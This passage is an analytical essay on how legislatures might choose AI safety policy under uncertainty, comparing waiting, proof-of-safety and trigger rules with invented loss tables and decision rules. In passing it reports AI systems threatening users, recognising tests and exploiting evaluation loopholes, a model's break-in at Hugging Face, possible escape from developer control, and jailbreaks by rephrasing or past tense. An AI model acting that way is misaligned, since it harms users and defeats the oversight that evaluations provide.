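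Data about existing systems do not help much either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a count of deaths caused by AI would probably yield a very low estimate of extinction risk, but that estimate would apply only to today's technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch is not an explanation. They conclude that the "burden of evidence is thus asymmetric", and that people who want restrictions must justify their estimates. This is a good reason not to base a law on a figure such as 3%, and an equally good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that the risk is negligible.

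Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay, noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply this doubt to their own forecast. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. They advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepts this but adds that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

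In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander had already criticized a looser argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander called the mistake he saw in this the safe uncertainty fallacy, which moves from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". In his example, astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would take comfort from the lack of any record of alien attacks, and listing 99 harmless reasons for the visit would not make an attack unlikely.

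Alexander also shows how easily people can find a base rate to suit them. No major invention has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But he claims that each more intelligent species in the human line wiped out the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100%.

He is right that ignorance does not make safety the default. But his rule that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance works less well. A person who had no idea whether AI would soon become dangerous, soon become powerful but manageable, or stall would have to give each outcome 50%, for a total of 150%.

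Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they accept forecasts of AI milestones as a guide to policy, but they object to the use of extinction estimates. Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends even those in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She thinks that probabilities for rare, distant events can still be useful to policymakers. According to a summary of her post, published forecasts also let readers see who predicts AI progress well. That is true, but as the example of the two forecasters shows, a record would have to be impossibly long to reveal who exaggerates very small risks.

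### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem without relying on probabilities, calling it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve within months, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, reviews the science for governments and recommends no policies.

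Many politicians and researchers would rather wait for more evidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that regulation must be based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. There is a good case for this caution, because a rule aimed at a danger that nobody understands may cost a great deal and protect no one. Bommasani and his co-authors also limit their demand to policies that would be hard to undo.

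Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding strong evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect certain risks. The demand in effect puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the regulation, since they lose while the evidence is missing. Casper and his coauthors also think the existing evidence is skewed. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study easily measured harms more than others, and an unprecedented harm leaves no data until it happens.

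They compare the debate with earlier ones over tobacco and climate change, in which industries called for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because a demand for proof delays only the side that has to meet it. American drug law requires scientific proof from the company, which delays the drug rather than the regulation.

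Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is to separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a type of release. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Thin evidence may justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting duty at once, because the reports would supply some of the missing evidence. Without such a duty, some evidence will never exist. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might use the documents in court.

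Nearly all of the 15 proposals from Casper and colleagues would give developers a burden of production immediately and leave the burden of persuasion for later. Critics worry about the cost and about a slide towards stricter rules. Casper and colleagues concede that this "regulatory creep" is real, but answer that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is a little optimistic, because an agency set up to read reports has its own reasons to ask for more. Still, the two camps are fairly close on this point, since Bommasani and his co-authors also want a registry and incident reports, though they do not say what regulators should do to get them. The harder disagreement is about which models developers may release in the meantime.

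### Three policies in three futures

A legislature choosing a policy for the next few years could let developers release models until somebody proves that one is dangerous, or it could require them to prove safety before each release. It could also adopt a trigger rule, which lets developers proceed until the evidence specified in the rule appears.

AI might soon gain a dangerous capability, such as the ability to escape its developer's control. It might instead gain impressive but manageable capabilities, such as completing year-long software projects that people can still supervise, or progress might stall. The losses in this table are invented.

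| Policy | Dangerous capability soon | Manageable capability soon | Stall | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for proof of danger | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Require proof of safety | 10 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Trigger rule | 35 | 10 | 2 | 35 | 25 |

Waiting does no harm unless the danger is real, in which case the harm is disastrous. A requirement to prove safety prevents most of that harm, but it also holds back useful models if the capability is manageable. The trigger rule is less of a burden in that case, because developers only have to run tests and deal with the occasional false alarm. But if the danger is real, some harm occurs under the trigger rule before the safeguards take effect.

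The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option with the smallest worst loss, a rule that needs no probabilities. Here that option is requiring proof of safety, whose worst loss is 30, compared with 35 for the trigger rule and 100 for waiting.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe the standard objection to this rule, which is that it considers only the worst state, however bad that state is. The rule also ignores how unlikely the worst state may be, so the legislature would make the same choice even if the dangerous future had a one-in-a-billion chance. It would still require proof of safety if that policy cost 34 in every future, although the trigger rule would then cost far less in two of the three. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of economic models of climate policy, calls decisions made this way "often too conservative".

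Another rule, suggested by the statistician Leonard Savage, is to choose the policy whose worst regret is smallest. A policy's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for the future that arrives. If the danger is real, requiring proof of safety is best, with a loss of 10. The trigger rule loses 35 in that future, so its regret is 25, and waiting has a regret of 90. If the capability is manageable, waiting is best, and requiring proof of safety has a regret of 30. The trigger rule has the smallest worst regret, at 25. Economists have applied this method to climate policy, where they disagree about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause and how much damage the warming will do.

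When policies are compared by regret, however, the choice between two can depend on a third that nobody would choose. Suppose waiting becomes politically impossible, so the legislature removes it from the list. The trigger rule is now the best policy for a manageable capability, with a loss of 10, so the regret of requiring proof of safety falls from 30 to 20. The trigger rule's worst regret is still 25, so the legislature switches from the trigger rule to requiring proof of safety.

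Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a robust choice may legitimately depend on the available options in this way. This is partly reasonable, because nobody can regret missing an opportunity they never had. But it could let lobbyists change the outcome by adding a hopeless proposal to the agenda or getting one removed.

### Ranges of probability

A legislature that rejects single probabilities could still use a range. Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, uses a die to explain why. One side has a star, two are blank and nobody has seen the other three. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which he calls Belief. Two sides are blank, so it is at most 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. Someone who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but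 that figure would not show how much they do not know.

An expert who gives a 25% chance of AI catastrophe may likewise have strong evidence for that figure, or may have almost no evidence and be guessing. Lohn would ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side. In simple cases such as the die, Belief and Plausibility mark the ends of a range of probabilities, but he warns that they do not always do so, especially when experts contradict each other.

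In the legislature's case, suppose everyone accepts a 50% chance of a stall and disagrees only about the chance of danger, *d*. The chance of a manageable capability is then 0.5 − *d*, and the expected losses are:

- waiting: 100*d*
- trigger rule: 35*d* + 10(0.5 − *d*) + 1 = 6 + 25*d*
- proof of safety: 10*d* + 30(0.5 − *d*) + 2.5 = 17.5 − 20*d*

Waiting has the lowest expected loss if *d* is below 8%, the trigger rule if it is between 8% and about 26%, and requiring proof of safety if it is higher. Two experts who estimate *d* at 10% and 25% can therefore support the same policy. If experts agree only that *d* is between 5% and 30%, each of the three policies is best for some values in that range.

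An honest range is often too wide to settle which policy is best. The legislature could compare each policy's expected loss at the point in the range least favourable to it. That loss is 30 for waiting, 16.5 for requiring proof of safety and 13.5 for the trigger rule, so the legislature would adopt the trigger rule. But if one expert persuaded the others to raise the top of the range above 42%, it would have to require proof of safety instead. The experts would then argue about where the range ends rather than about the probability.

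### Robust decision making

In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged RAND's combat modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions. Robert Lempert and others at RAND later developed robust decision making, a method for using models that cannot predict.

The analysts test a proposed plan by running a computer model many times with different assumptions about the future. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, then revise it and test it again. They prefer a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures to one that does best in the future they think most likely. The revised plan often includes signs to watch for and actions to take if they appear, much like a trigger rule. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar aim when they advise choosing policies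 that suit many different estimates of AI risk.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, question whether this is a sound basis for choosing a policy, and one of their doubts is about settling for a result that is good enough. If the legislature will accept any loss up to 30, only the requirement to prove safety is acceptable in every future, but if it will accept losses up to 35, the trigger rule is too. Someone has to set that limit, and their choice may determine which policy is adopted.

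Their other doubt is that robustness may depend on unstated probabilities. If the acceptable loss is 10, each policy passes in two of the three futures. Now suppose an analyst splits the manageable future in two, one in which AI mainly helps scientists and one in which it mainly helps engineers, with the same losses in both. Waiting and the trigger rule now pass in three of the four futures, and requiring proof of safety still passes in only two, although nothing about AI has changed. By counting futures, the analyst has treated them as equally likely, which is the mistake Alexander found in the argument about the starship.

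These are strong objections to using the method to choose the best option. But Lempert and his colleagues mostly use it to find out what would make a plan fail, which doesn't require counting futures.

### If the trigger comes too late

The trigger rule's loss of 35 depends on the evidence appearing early enough for the safeguards to prevent most of the harm. Suppose the safeguards start later and the loss is 45. The rule's worst regret then rises from 25 to 35, above the 30 for requiring proof of safety, so a legislature that wants the smallest worst regret would require proof of safety. This switch happens once the loss passes 40. With a 50% chance of a stall, the range in which the trigger rule has the lowest expected loss shrinks to between about 9% and 21%.

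The loss of 30 from requiring proof of safety when the capability is manageable is also based on an assumption that the requirement won't be lifted early. If the legislature could recognise its mistake and lift the requirement early, that loss might fall to 15. Requiring proof of safety would then have a worst loss and worst regret of 15. With the original trigger rule as the alternative, it would have the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of danger was above about 13%.

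The choice between these two policies therefore depends on how soon warning signs appear, whether safeguards are ready by then, and how easily a government can lift a restriction. All three are easier to investigate than the probability of extinction.

### How early the warning comes

How much warning people expect depends on how fast they think AI will develop. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow change, which would let people learn from small failures. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop that produces a huge jump in capability. In that case, a government might still be studying the first warning when a far more capable model appeared. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed suggests that warning times are getting shorter, although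 it does not show that such a jump is coming.

Tests are also becoming a less reliable source of warnings. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. The break-in at Hugging Face gave a warning before anything worse happened, but that warning came from the incident itself rather than from a test.

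A trigger can come late even when evaluators see the evidence. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's announcement in November came about four months later, which is longer than METR's time horizon now takes to double.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards against biological weapons without waiting for proof of danger and before any known attack. Nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented an attack or the companies were responding to a false alarm.

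### Whether safeguards are ready

The biological weapons cases also show that a developer can have safeguards ready on the day it releases a model, though these are far from perfect. According to Bengio and colleagues, harmful answers have become harder to get from models, but users can still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. In one set of experiments, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough. Developers therefore use several layers of protection, so that one may stop what another misses.

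Safeguards against a model's own actions are less developed, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A trigger rule that calls for safeguards nobody has invented can still work if it also requires the developer to stop until they exist. Once stopped, the developer would have to prove safety, as it would under the stricter policy.

Governments act more slowly than AI developers. Bengio and colleagues note that major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. A legislature that began drafting after the first alarming test would probably finish long after the law was needed. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the staff and powers to act early and to expand or revise their measures as conditions change. A law that sets a trigger rule must therefore name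 in advance the evidence, the response and the official who can order it. The American bills that would create such a power are still pending.

### How easily a restriction can be lifted

Some restrictions on AI have been easy to reverse. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI in January 2025, about 15 months after it was signed. The Commerce Department withdrew its licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 after 18 days. Acts of Congress usually last much longer. The chemicals law of 1976 stood for 40 years despite its poor results. Bengio and colleagues warn that early action on AI could similarly entrench ineffective measures.

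An expiry date, like those in the FRONTIER Act, makes this less likely. But a rule that is easy to lift may also disappear for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Trump revoked the order after a change of government, not because new tests had shown that the models were safe.

Lifting a restriction at the right time also takes evidence. To learn that a capability is manageable, officials need tests that the models cannot recognise as tests, access to the developer's records, and people who can interpret the results and the records. They would need the same things to know when a trigger rule should take effect. Without them, a government that requires developers to prove safety might lift the requirement too early or keep it for years too long.
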